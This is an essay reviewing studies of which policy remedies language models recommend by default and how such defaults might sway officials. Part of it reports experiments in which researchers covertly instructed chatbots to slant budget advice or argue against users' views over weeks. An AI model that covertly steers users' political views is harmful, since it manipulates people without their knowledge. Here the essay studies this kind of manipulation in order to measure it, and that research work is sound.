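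Six models chose a policy in each of the 160 city scenarios: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. Except for Granite, the models made the same first choice as one another about 70% to 80% of the time. Their rankings of the remaining options were less alike, although the reasons they gave were very similar. An official who consults several chatbots may therefore get the same first recommendation from most of them.

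Two experts from each city except Macau then ranked the options in ten local scenarios and in the ten general ones. The table compares GPT-4.1's choices in the local scenarios with the experts' choices. The ranking scores run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

| City | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and experts | Same first choice: the two experts | Ranking: GPT-4.1 and experts | Ranking: the two experts |
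|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts' first choices about half the time, twice as often as random picking would. In all three cities, it agreed with the experts' first choices at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. In Johannesburg, though, it ranked about 64% of pairs of options in the same order as an expert did, while the two experts agreed on 75%.

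Ten scenarios per city is very few. The two South Bend experts made the same first choice in two of the ten, slightly less often than if they had picked at random. Matching experts who disagree this much isn't a great achievement, but their disagreement also means there is no single right answer to judge a model against.

### Safety and belonging

GPT-4.1 tended to favour policies that protect life, health and physical safety. The experts more often favoured policies that help people plan their lives, such as skills training and a say in how services operate, or help them belong, such as peer support.

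One South Bend scenario concerns people who live in their vehicles. GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park where they could sleep safely, while the human expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms. The car park would probably help more people this week, but they would still be living in their cars.

The monitoring in GPT-4.1's answer is meant to protect the residents rather than punish them. The same guards and cameras can do both, since a guard who keeps thieves away from parked cars can also order the people inside them to leave. If the city opened the car park and then fined anyone who slept in a car elsewhere, the same policy would support enforcement. A researcher who only counted words such as "monitored" and "security" would miss this difference.

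The benchmark can't show whether GPT-4.1 prefers punishment to help, because punishment isn't one of the options. Every option has to restore people's capabilities, and the organisation choosing among them is a non-profit, which can't fine or arrest anyone. GPT-4.1 and the experts mostly disagree about which kinds of services to provide. Giving homeless people a say in decisions, which the experts prefer, comes closer to structural change, but skills training leaves the housing market as it is.

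Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that the preference for immediate safety may come from how people write about homelessness in countries that dominate the training data. In the ten general scenarios, GPT-4.1 agreed with one South Bend expert on six, a Barcelona expert on four and a Johannesburg expert on two. This would fit an American lean, but the numbers are small.

### Local context and a simulation

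Le Coz and colleagues found that the four models from outside OpenAI agreed with the main Johannesburg expert more often in the local scenarios than in the general ones. Adding a sentence that named the city and asked the model to take the location into account raised agreement further, even when the scenario already described Johannesburg. Users can easily add such a sentence, but they have to know it's needed.

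The researchers then used a simulation to estimate which choices would work better in three Barcelona scenarios where GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. The simulation has 80 people with 14 needs, such as food, shelter and friendship. Each simulated hour, a person picks one of 11 actions to meet the most pressing need, and a table records how well each action meets each need. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, read each policy and adjusted a few numbers in the table by no more than about 0.03. The simulation ran for two simulated months, ten times with each policy and ten times without.

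GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better than the expert's in all three scenarios and on all four groups of needs. The largest difference was in the first scenario, where satisfaction with belonging (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.021 under GPT-4.1's policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's. The policies were nearly tied in the second scenario.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 chose better. The list of actions for homeless people includes going to a reception centre, begging, stealing food and going to prison, but not moving into a home. Only the reception centre meets the need for shelter, so a policy that gives people permanent flats can't show its main benefit. Two months is also too short for the benefits of skills training to appear. The results also depend on DeepSeek-R1's predictions of what each policy does. If language models share a tendency to favour immediate safety, DeepSeek-R1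 may also predict larger effects for safety policies.

### Ranking people for housing help

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used records from St. Louis to test how models decide which homeless households get help first when there are more households than places. A model that blamed people for their circumstances might give lower priority to those with prison records or addictions.

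In the first task, eight models saw ten pairs of households and chose which one in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce programme with long-term support. The other would get emergency shelter. When the models saw only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven of the eight tended to choose the household with the lower risk. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently chose the needier one. When the models saw only the households' details, such as income and disability, they followed no clear principle. Ordinary people who did the same task in an earlier study behaved similarly.

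A model's choice of the lower-risk household may reflect an assumption that scarce housing should go where it will work best, rather than a judgement about who deserves help. Doctors often ration care this way in an emergency. Whatever the reason, the neediest households lose out, even though American homelessness services are supposed to put them first.

The second task used confidential answers from 1,584 assessments, so the researchers could use only models that ran on their own computers. They had two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, compare households two at a time, and used the results to build separate full rankings for single adults, families and young people. When they ran the same model twice on the same group, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A household's place on the list therefore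 depended heavily on the run.

The models' rankings also barely correlated with the official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22). Critics say those scores are biased against some groups, so disagreeing with them isn't always a mistake. But the models predicted caseworkers' decisions no better than the scores did. For single adults, the main official score predicted who had received intensive help moderately well, Llama somewhat less well, and DeepSeek hardly at all. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models predicted this well.

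For single adults, having been in prison or jail more than ten times was one of the five answers that most influenced one Llama ranking and one DeepSeek ranking, but it raised people's rank in one and lowered it in the other. So the models don't seem to have consistently penalised people with records. Larger models might be more consistent, but that would be an improvement only if they weighed the answers appropriately.

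### Crime, drugs and migration

The claim that models default to enforcement is largely untested. To test it, a researcher would have to ask models a question such as "How should our city reduce burglary?" and count how often penalties and policing came first. In the studies closest to the subject, researchers instead named the measures and asked models to judge them.

Models look most ready to call for enforcement in a study of doorbell cameras, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models frames from 928 home surveillance videos. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police, and repeated each question three times per video. The table leaves out GPT-4's many refusals.

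| Model | Said that a crime was happening | Recommended calling the police |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 of 2,002 (0.5%) | 109 of 538 (20%) |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 of 2,784 | 1,284 of 2,784 (46%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 of 2,784 (12%) | 1,237 of 2,784 (44%) |

Gemini never said that a crime was happening but recommended the police nearly half the time. These answers can be consistent, since someone who can't tell whether a stranger is a burglar might reasonably want an officer to check. Human annotators saw a theft or an attempted break-in in 39% of the videos, so the overall rate of police recommendations wasn't absurd. But the models weren't good at picking out the videos that warranted police, and their recommendations were associated with the racial makeup of the neighbourhood, though not with the skin tone of the person in the video. An unnecessary police call can frighten or endanger someone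 who is only waiting at a door.

The result is weak evidence of a default because the prompt described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", named the police, and offered no alternative such as speaking to the visitor. These models are also more than two years old.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) suggests that newer models tend not to favor punishment. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between pairs of American policy proposals, then used each model's choices to rank 136 proposals. The rankings were fairly coherent and correctly predicted about 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

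Six of the seven models ranked a proposal to expand the death penalty and toughen punishments among their bottom three. Four ranked a proposal to end mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences and decriminalise marijuana among their top three. On migration, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 9B all ranked a border wall with mass deportations near the bottom. The seven did not include Grok, which wrote more favourably about deportation than other models did in the Swedish study.

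The models accepted some forms of compulsion. GPT-5.4 mini's favourite proposal was a ban on discrimination over sexual orientation and gender, and MiMo V2.5 Pro's was a requirement that AI developers assess risks, both of which compel organisations. The least popular proposals mostly use state power against individuals, by executing them, deporting them, drafting them into the army or denying them abortions. A model could therefore dislike prison sentences for drug users and still recommend fines for landlords.

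These rankings also leave out most of what a city can do about crime. The death penalty and mass deportation are extreme measures, and a model that ranks them last might still recommend more patrols or cameras. The drug proposal combines two reforms, so its ranking may reflect support for only one of them.

A preference between two named policies might not affect a model's behaviour either. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked high than for those ranked low. So the preferences don't work as incentives, but they may still affect advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations, and policy advice seems closer to donation advice than to a writing competition.

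School discipline would be another good test, because schools can choose between punishing a pupil and finding out what is wrong. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about pupils from different backgrounds. The study tests whether advice depends on the pupil's background, and its fixed options limit what it can show about the models' default responses.

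*TutorCaseBench* (2026) had eleven models write their own replies to pupils who refused tasks, became upset or stopped paying attention. It checked each reply against methods that had worked in published case studies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, used at least one such method in 55.8% of cases. But a reply that threatened detention and one that was merely vague would both count as failures, so the scores don't show how often the models turned to punishment.

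## How to measure a default across policy domains

A model might answer a one-sentence question about high rents with "build more homes" and, if allowed a longer answer, list rent control fourth. The same model might put rent control second when asked to rank four named options, and predict that it will reduce the number of rental homes when asked about its effects. These answers are compatible, but four researchers who each used one of the tasks could publish findings that seem to conflict.

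Some of the disagreement between the three views probably comes from differences in method. Rozado collected long answers about housing, while Peter and colleagues collected single sentences about poverty, and they compared their models with different baselines. We can only tell whether studies really disagree if they use the same task and baseline.

### What each task measures

| Task | A prompt about high rents | What it measures | What it misses |
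|---|---|---|---|
| One best answer | "In one sentence, how should the city lower rents?" | The lever that comes first | Everything the model would put second |
| Open list | "How could the city lower rents?" | The levers a reader gets to see | Which of them the model favours |
| Ranking fixed options | "Rank rent control, vouchers, new building and eviction limits" | Priorities among named levers | Levers that the researcher left out |
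| Dividing a budget | "Split €100 million among these ten programmes" | Trade-offs between things that cost money | Rules that cost the state little, such as rent control |
| Predicting an effect | "Does rent control reduce the number of homes to let?" | Beliefs about consequences | What the model would recommend |
| Drafting a memo | "Write a memo on rents for the housing committee" | The text an official would receive | Little, but memos are slow to code, and the request often picks a side |

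Only the one-sentence answer, the open list and the memo can reveal a default in the strict sense, because the other tasks name the levers in advance. These open tasks also resemble how people in government use chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the examples of an official who wants a summary of a complex policy area and an adviser who wants to brainstorm proposals.

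A researcher can also follow an open list with "What else?" *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes what a model offers in ordinary use from what a user can recover by asking for more, and measures both as coverage, the share of a reference list of valid answers that the model produces. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, leading models named only about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list. In ten attempts at proving that there are infinitely many primes, they always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know of at least 200 proofs.

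For policy, the hard part is compiling the reference list. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but people who want to clear tent camps and people who want to abolish private landlords each think the other's remedy is invalid. A researcher could avoid judging which remedies are valid by including every one that some government has tried or some party has proposed. Comparing a model's first answer with its later ones would still show which remedies it can produce but leaves out by default, such as land trusts that it mentions only at the third request.

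### Forced choices and free text

Many researchers have used fixed statements because the answers are easy to count. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), for example, describes how political scientists and computer scientists had chatbots take positions on statements from Danish candidate questionnaires.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the format matters. It used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten had pushed the models to pick an option. Without that push, all ten models in the new study often failed to pick one, and several never picked one.

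The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each statement in free text, for instance as a blog post, while still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 statements across ten slightly different wordings of the multiple-choice question, such as one that asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts".

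About two-thirds of the switches on economic statements moved the model to the right, so the multiple-choice test alone would have made these models look more left-wing than their essays did. But since every switch was from agreement to disagreement, I suspect much of this shift has little to do with politics.

The two models may simply have agreed too readily in the multiple-choice format, whatever the statement said.

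*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test to place models politically, concedes that fixed choices lose the richness of open answers, but argues that they give a consistent basis for large comparisons. That is a fair reason to use fixed choices to compare models, but they don't help find a default, because a model that has to accept or reject rent control can't leave it out of its answer.

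Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test, *IssueBench*, from messages people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of conversations. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, and combined every version with every template to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran a sample of these on eight models, and each model took the same stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues.

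A model's stance on an issue is different from its choice of policy lever. "Helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" were among the issues that GPT-4o mini wrote about most favourably. An essay in favour of helping the homeless would get the same stance score whether it recommended shelters, cash or a land tax. For studying defaults, the templates are more useful than the scores, since a researcher could reuse them and code the remedies in the answers.

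### What each baseline implies

Peter and colleagues chose base models as their baseline because a base model can receive the same prompts as the assistant built from it. A collection of human writing would differ in other ways, such as who wrote it and for whom. They also call the choice conservative. Base models are already less varied than human writing, so the comparison should understate how much variety has been lost.

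This argument works for variety as a whole but not for any single lever. If a base model proposes landlord reform more often than people do, proposing it less often after post-training could bring the assistant closer to people. The baseline is also unavailable for most commercial assistants, whose developers don't release the base models.

A web search shows what users might have read without a chatbot. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 kinds of request about each of 155 topics to 27 models. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and compared their variety with that of the top 40 Google results. Their measure is

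$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. If a source makes 50 different claims equally often, $D$ is 50. If it repeats a few of them constantly, $D$ is lower. Search scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621, so search was at least 18.7% more varied.

Wright and colleagues also found that newer models were mostly more varied than older ones. This finding and the evidence that post-training narrows answers can both be true, because Wright and colleagues compared successive assistants with one another, while Peter and colleagues compared assistants with base models. Assistants could be getting more varied every year and still be less varied than the base models they come from.

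The search baseline overstates the variety that most searchers see, because few people read 40 pages. A count of claims also doesn't measure the variety of policy levers, since a page with 50 different facts about solar panels would score well.

A model's default can be compared with expert opinion, public opinion, real budgets or published research, and each is a different standard. Röttger and colleagues compared models with the public using answers to 20 yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, an American website whose users volunteer their opinions. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the questions. But a voter who ticks "yes" to rent control might never think of it when asked how to lower rents, so a fair comparison would ask people and models the same open question.

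Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used real budgets as their baseline, but budgets mostly record past commitments. A model that copied last year's spending would match them closely, so a researcher would mistake a strong status quo bias for accuracy. Lee and colleagues used published findings, which are a good standard for judging beliefs about a policy's effects. Judging a recommendation also requires a view of which effects matter most.

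The next table applies all six baselines to a model that recommends rent control in 10% of its answers about high rents. The percentages are invented, but economists do tend to be more sceptical of rent control than the public is.

| Baseline | Invented result | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Recommends it in 15% of answers | Too rare |
| Web search | 10% of top pages recommend it | About right |
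| Economists | 2% name it as the best remedy | Too common |
| The public | 30% name it as the best remedy | Far too rare |
| Real budgets | It costs the state almost nothing | No verdict |
| Published evidence | It protects sitting tenants but can reduce supply | Depends on the goal |

A headline that the model is "biased against rent control" would be true by two of these baselines and false by two others. The finding should therefore include the baseline, as in "recommends rent control less often than the public does".

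### An expert baseline from China

Experts are the natural baseline for quality. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) compared models with experts on a small scale. They took ten papers that the *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024, on subjects such as elderly care and insurance for delivery riders, and removed the policy recommendations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 read the rest of each paper and wrote their own recommendations. Three experts then ranked the models' recommendations and the originals without knowing the source of each.

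DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The human researchers usually ranked between them. The experts praised R1's specific measures and numerical targets but thought the humans paid more attention to costs and risks.

One step in the method may have helped R1. The humans had written paragraphs and the models had written bullet points, so Ke and colleagues had R1 itself condense the human text into bullet points. Separate experts checked that the meaning survived, but summaries tend to lose detail, and the judges liked R1's answers for their detail. Some of the papers may also have been in R1's training data.

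Ke and colleagues measured the quality of recommendations and did not count levers, but the two cases they print suggest that a count would be useful. For delivery riders, R1 proposed fines of two to three times any unpaid contributions, credit ratings for platforms, and priority in school admissions for workers who pay in. For families caring for disabled older people, the human researchers proposed paid care leave and subsidies for carers. GPT-4o also proposed more financial support, as well as promoting respect for parents. Coding all 30 sets of recommendations by lever would show whether the models and the researchers prefer different levers when they start from the same facts. But this would probably understate the models' defaults, because each paper's analysis already points towards certain remedies.

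### A protocol

A better study would start with several domains, chosen before anyone sees the models' answers. A reasonable set of eight would be homelessness, rents, burglary, drugs, emissions, health, school discipline and migration. Governments usually respond to some of these problems with enforcement and to others with services, so a model that proposes the same lever for most of them would be easy to identify.

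The prompts should come from real requests where possible, as in IssueBench, and should avoid words such as "concrete" and "innovative" that favour some levers. They should also vary who is meant to act, because a question about what a city should do rules out national taxes.

Each question then needs matched framings. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) uses three versions of a choice in its experiments on people. One presents the two options neutrally, and the other two each present a different option as the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) counts a status quo effect only if people choose an option most often when it is the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when the other option is the status quo. The neutral version helps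 separate attachment to the status quo from dislike of the particular alternative. Because models also tend to answer "no", half the questions should ask whether to keep a policy and half whether to drop it.

Language and country need to be varied separately. Wright and colleagues asked about historical events and public figures in English, and for five of eight countries the answers reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language version. A researcher who asks about Berlin only in German and about Birmingham only in English can't tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the language or the place. Asking about both cities in both languages separates the two effects.

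With eight domains, 20 wordings, three framings, four languages and ten repetitions, each model would give 19,200 answers. People can't code that many, so they should code a random sample of perhaps 1,000. A model can code the rest after researchers have checked its coding against the sample. Every answer gets three separate codes: the causes it names, the levers it mentions, and the lever it mainly recommends. The two lever codes use the seven classes, while causes need their own short list, such as individual choices, illness, prices and laws.

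Raw agreement between coders can mislead when one class is very common. Suppose 90% of answers recommend services. Two coders who assigned labels at random, each using "services" 90% of the time and one other label for the rest, would agree on 82% of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders agreed on 88% of these answers, kappa would be only 0.33, which is poor. Researchers should report kappa for each class, because coders may agree about vouchers but not about structural change.

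### Formulas and an invented example

The simplest measure is the share of answers that recommend each class, $p_c = n_c / N$, where $n_c$ is the number of answers that recommend class $c$ and $N$ is the total. These shares add up to 100% if each answer gets one main code, but the shares of answers that mention each class usually add up to more, because one answer can mention several classes.

To compare a class with its share $q_c$ in the baseline, the researcher can use the log-odds ratio:

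$$L_c = \ln\frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{q_c/(1-q_c)}$$

The logarithm is positive if the model recommends the class more often than the baseline does. If a count is zero, the logarithm is undefined, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to each count.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence summarises the difference across all the classes at once:

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}, \qquad m_c = \frac{p_c+q_c}{2}$$

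It is 0 if the model and the baseline have identical shares and 1 if they have no class in common.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. They show the main recommendations of one model and of a panel of experts who answered the same questions about rough sleeping and burglary.

| Class | Rough sleeping: model | Rough sleeping: panel | $L_c$ | Burglary: model | Burglary: panel | $L_c$ |
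|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 2% | 5% | -0.95 | 30% | 40% | -0.44 |
| Technical fix | 8% | 5% | +0.50 | 40% | 15% | +1.33 |
| Market instrument | 10% | 10% | 0 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Information and education | 5% | 5% | 0 | 15% | 10% | +0.46 |
| Services | 60% | 40% | +0.81 | 8% | 20% | -1.06 |
| Redistribution | 10% | 15% | -0.46 | 3% | 8% | -1.03 |
| Structural change | 5% | 20% | -1.56 | 2% | 5% | -0.95 |

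The divergence is 0.060 for rough sleeping and 0.084 for burglary. More than half of the rough sleeping figure comes from the missing structural change, and about half of the burglary figure comes from the extra technical fixes, such as better locks and street lighting. The divergence alone doesn't show which levers account for it, so reports should always give the shares alongside it.

Pooling the domains would hide large differences in opposite directions. The model recommends services much more often than the panel for rough sleeping and much less often for burglary, but averaged over both domains, its share is 34% and the panel's is 30%. For technical fixes and structural change, the model differs from the panel in the same direction in both domains. These are better candidates for a general default, though two domains are too few to establish one.

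Wright and colleagues' measure of variety, $D$, also works here. For rough sleeping, $D$ is 3.8 for the model and 5.2 for the panel. The model's recommendations are therefore about as varied as if they were spread evenly over four classes, and the panel's as if they were spread evenly over five.

The last step is to find out what the lean depends on. For each class, the researcher can model the log-odds ratio as

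$$L_{mdw} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_w + e_{mdw}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the effect of the model, $b_d$ of the domain and $c_w$ of the wording, and $e_{mdw}$ is whatever remains. The variance of each effect, divided by the total, gives its share. Using log-odds ratios instead of raw shares matters, because burglary and rough sleeping call for different remedies and a sensible adviser's raw shares would vary too.

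In the invented example, the ratio for structural change is about 0.3 above its average in one domain and 0.3 below it in the other. Suppose the ratio also varies by 0.2 either side of its average between two models and by 0.6 either side between two wordings, and that nothing else affects it. The variances are then 0.09 for domain, 0.04 for model and 0.36 for wording. Wording accounts for about 73% of the total and model choice for only 8%, which would favour the third view. If model choice accounted for most of the variance, developers' decisions would be the better explanation. A large $\mu$ would be evidence of a default that all the models share, however the variance is divided.

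### What could go wrong

A model used to classify the answers may share the bias being measured. In the IssueBench study, Röttger and colleagues reduced this risk by checking 13 candidate models against people's labels for 500 answers. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false labels. It rarely mistook support for opposition, and in most of its errors it confused "only" with "mostly" in favour or against. But it was also one of the eight models whose answers the study examined for bias.

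A biased coder distorts the comparison less if it makes the same errors on the model's answers as on the panel's. Suppose it recognises only 70% of structural recommendations and codes the rest as services. In the rough sleeping example, the model's share would fall from 5% to 3.5% and the panel's from 20% to 14%. Both shares would be 30% too low, but the log-odds ratio would only move from -1.56 to -1.50. If the coder makes this mistake only with the model's answers, perhaps because they are more hedged, the ratio becomes -1.93 and the model's lean looks larger than it is. Researchers should therefore check the coder separately on answers from models and from people, and use coders from more than one company.

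The boundaries between classes are political as well. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents in four ways. An automated process with GPT produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using criteria they had written. They conclude that whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist.

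The result also depends on how remedies are sorted into the seven classes. Suppose that social housing makes up 8 of the panel's 20 percentage points for structural change and 1 of the model's 5. Moving social housing to services changes the log odds ratio for structural change from -1.56 to -1.19 and the one for services from +0.81 to +0.53. The model still leans toward services and away from structural change, but a critic could fairly call the lean much smaller. No coding scheme will satisfy everyone, so researchers should publish the individual remedies and let critics regroup them.

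Results may also go out of date within months. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits chatbots associated with American presidential candidates shifted over time. Companies update their assistants, change the hidden instructions and add web search, and any of these could alter which levers users see. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts every month, and recording the date and the version of each model, would be more useful than running one enormous study once.

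## Whether the default changes what people decide

A model could lean heavily towards one lever without affecting any policy if the people who read its answers ignore the lean or already agree with it. The default could change decisions by persuading readers that a lever is a good one, or by leaving out a lever so they never consider it. Most of the relevant experiments are about persuasion.

### Dividing a city's budget

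In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) report the experiment closest to a choice between policy levers. They asked 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, to act as a mayor and divide a city's remaining funds between public safety, veterans' services, education and welfare. Each person proposed a split, sent it to a chatbot (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for feedback, discussed it, and then submitted a final split. Hidden instructions gave the chatbot a liberal bias for one group and a conservative bias for another, while a third group talked to a neutral version.

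The shifts were largest when the chatbot's bias opposed the person's party. The table shows the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Group | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5 | -5.7 | -2.7 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | -6.6 | -1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

Both groups moved a little over 8% of the budget towards the chatbot's side after a conversation that typically lasted about five messages. Some of the changes were not clearly larger than in the neutral group. Still, Republicans moved money from the area closest to enforcement to services and welfare, which is the kind of shift a default might cause.

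An ordinary default would probably have a smaller effect than the one Fisher and colleagues found. They told the chatbot which side to take, and 48% of participants asked it for its opinion on the budget. Participants were also only playing the role of mayor, so they didn't have to defend the final split to a council or to voters.

A second task gives a hint about models without such instructions. People discussed obscure subjects, some of which liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. On those subjects, the neutral chatbot moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. A default could explain this, or people may like multifamily housing more once they know what it is.

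People who rated their knowledge of AI as above average shifted less in a few comparisons, but the difference was clear in only one, which concerned Democrats' opinions on subjects that conservatives support. About 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but this didn't seem to reduce its effect, as they shifted about as much as the rest.

A warning before the conversation seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments, one of them about housing policy, with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that developers or users can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. This is stronger evidence than Fisher and colleagues' comparison because Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned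 the warning.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people had to discuss a political subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

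Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. This was even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to give the subject more chances to come up.

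But rarity can't explain the whole difference. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on each of them was roughly

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

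### Where an unannounced default fits

A default resembles the covert arguments more than the open conversation. Nobody announces it, it may take up only a sentence or two, and most people seldom ask a chatbot about policy. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A default also doesn't address the user's objections, because it isn't meant to change anyone's mind.

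But the comparison with covert persuasion is too reassuring when people do ask about policy, because a council officer who asks how to reduce rough sleeping will see the default every time. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

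Even in that study, the researchers had told the model to slant its answers. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested answers without such an instruction. In it, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries then gave slightly more liberal answers than those who read Wikipedia's to related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

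| What people saw | Subject | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Short covert arguments over eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 0.034 |
| Default summaries instead of Wikipedia's (Shu and colleagues) | Strikes and protests | 0.14 |
| Slanted answers on an assigned subject (Velez and colleagues) | Social media | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 0.36 |

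These experiments used different subjects and scales, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a default on a question the user asked has an effect somewhere in the middle of the range. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations is small, since it would move a person from the middle of public opinion past only about 6% of other people. It could matter more if thousands of officials used the same model.

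### Choosing which options appear

All of those figures measure people's opinions about a subject already presented to them. A default can also determine which levers people think about at all. Researchers who study the news call this *agenda-setting*. Coverage may do little to change people's opinions on an issue but strongly affect which issues they consider important.

A hypothetical example shows why opinion surveys would miss this effect. Suppose half of all housing officers would choose eviction limits if they considered them, but only 40% would think of them unprompted. Of 100 officers working alone, 20 would choose eviction limits, compared with 50 if a model's list included that option. A survey of the officers' opinions on eviction limits would get the same answers in both cases, because the list changed nobody's opinion.

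*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found signs of agenda-setting in 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested sentences with either a positive or a critical slant. The odds that people wrote about a topic were 3.97 times higher when they saw at least one suggestion on it. If 10% of people would have covered a topic anyway, about 31% would cover it after seeing a suggestion. When the researchers counted only the words people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times higher.

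These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It completed what people had started to write, so someone who had already begun a sentence about addiction was more likely to get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups is more reliable. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays, a larger share than in the essays of people who wrote alone.

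In interviews, writers said they felt in control because they could reject any suggestion. One also said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" wouldn't have come to mind without the assistant. Bhat and colleagues point out that writers could choose which suggestions to accept but not which ideas they saw. Orchinik and Rand's warning might not help much here, because readers can't discount the omission of eviction limits the way they can discount an argument for vouchers.

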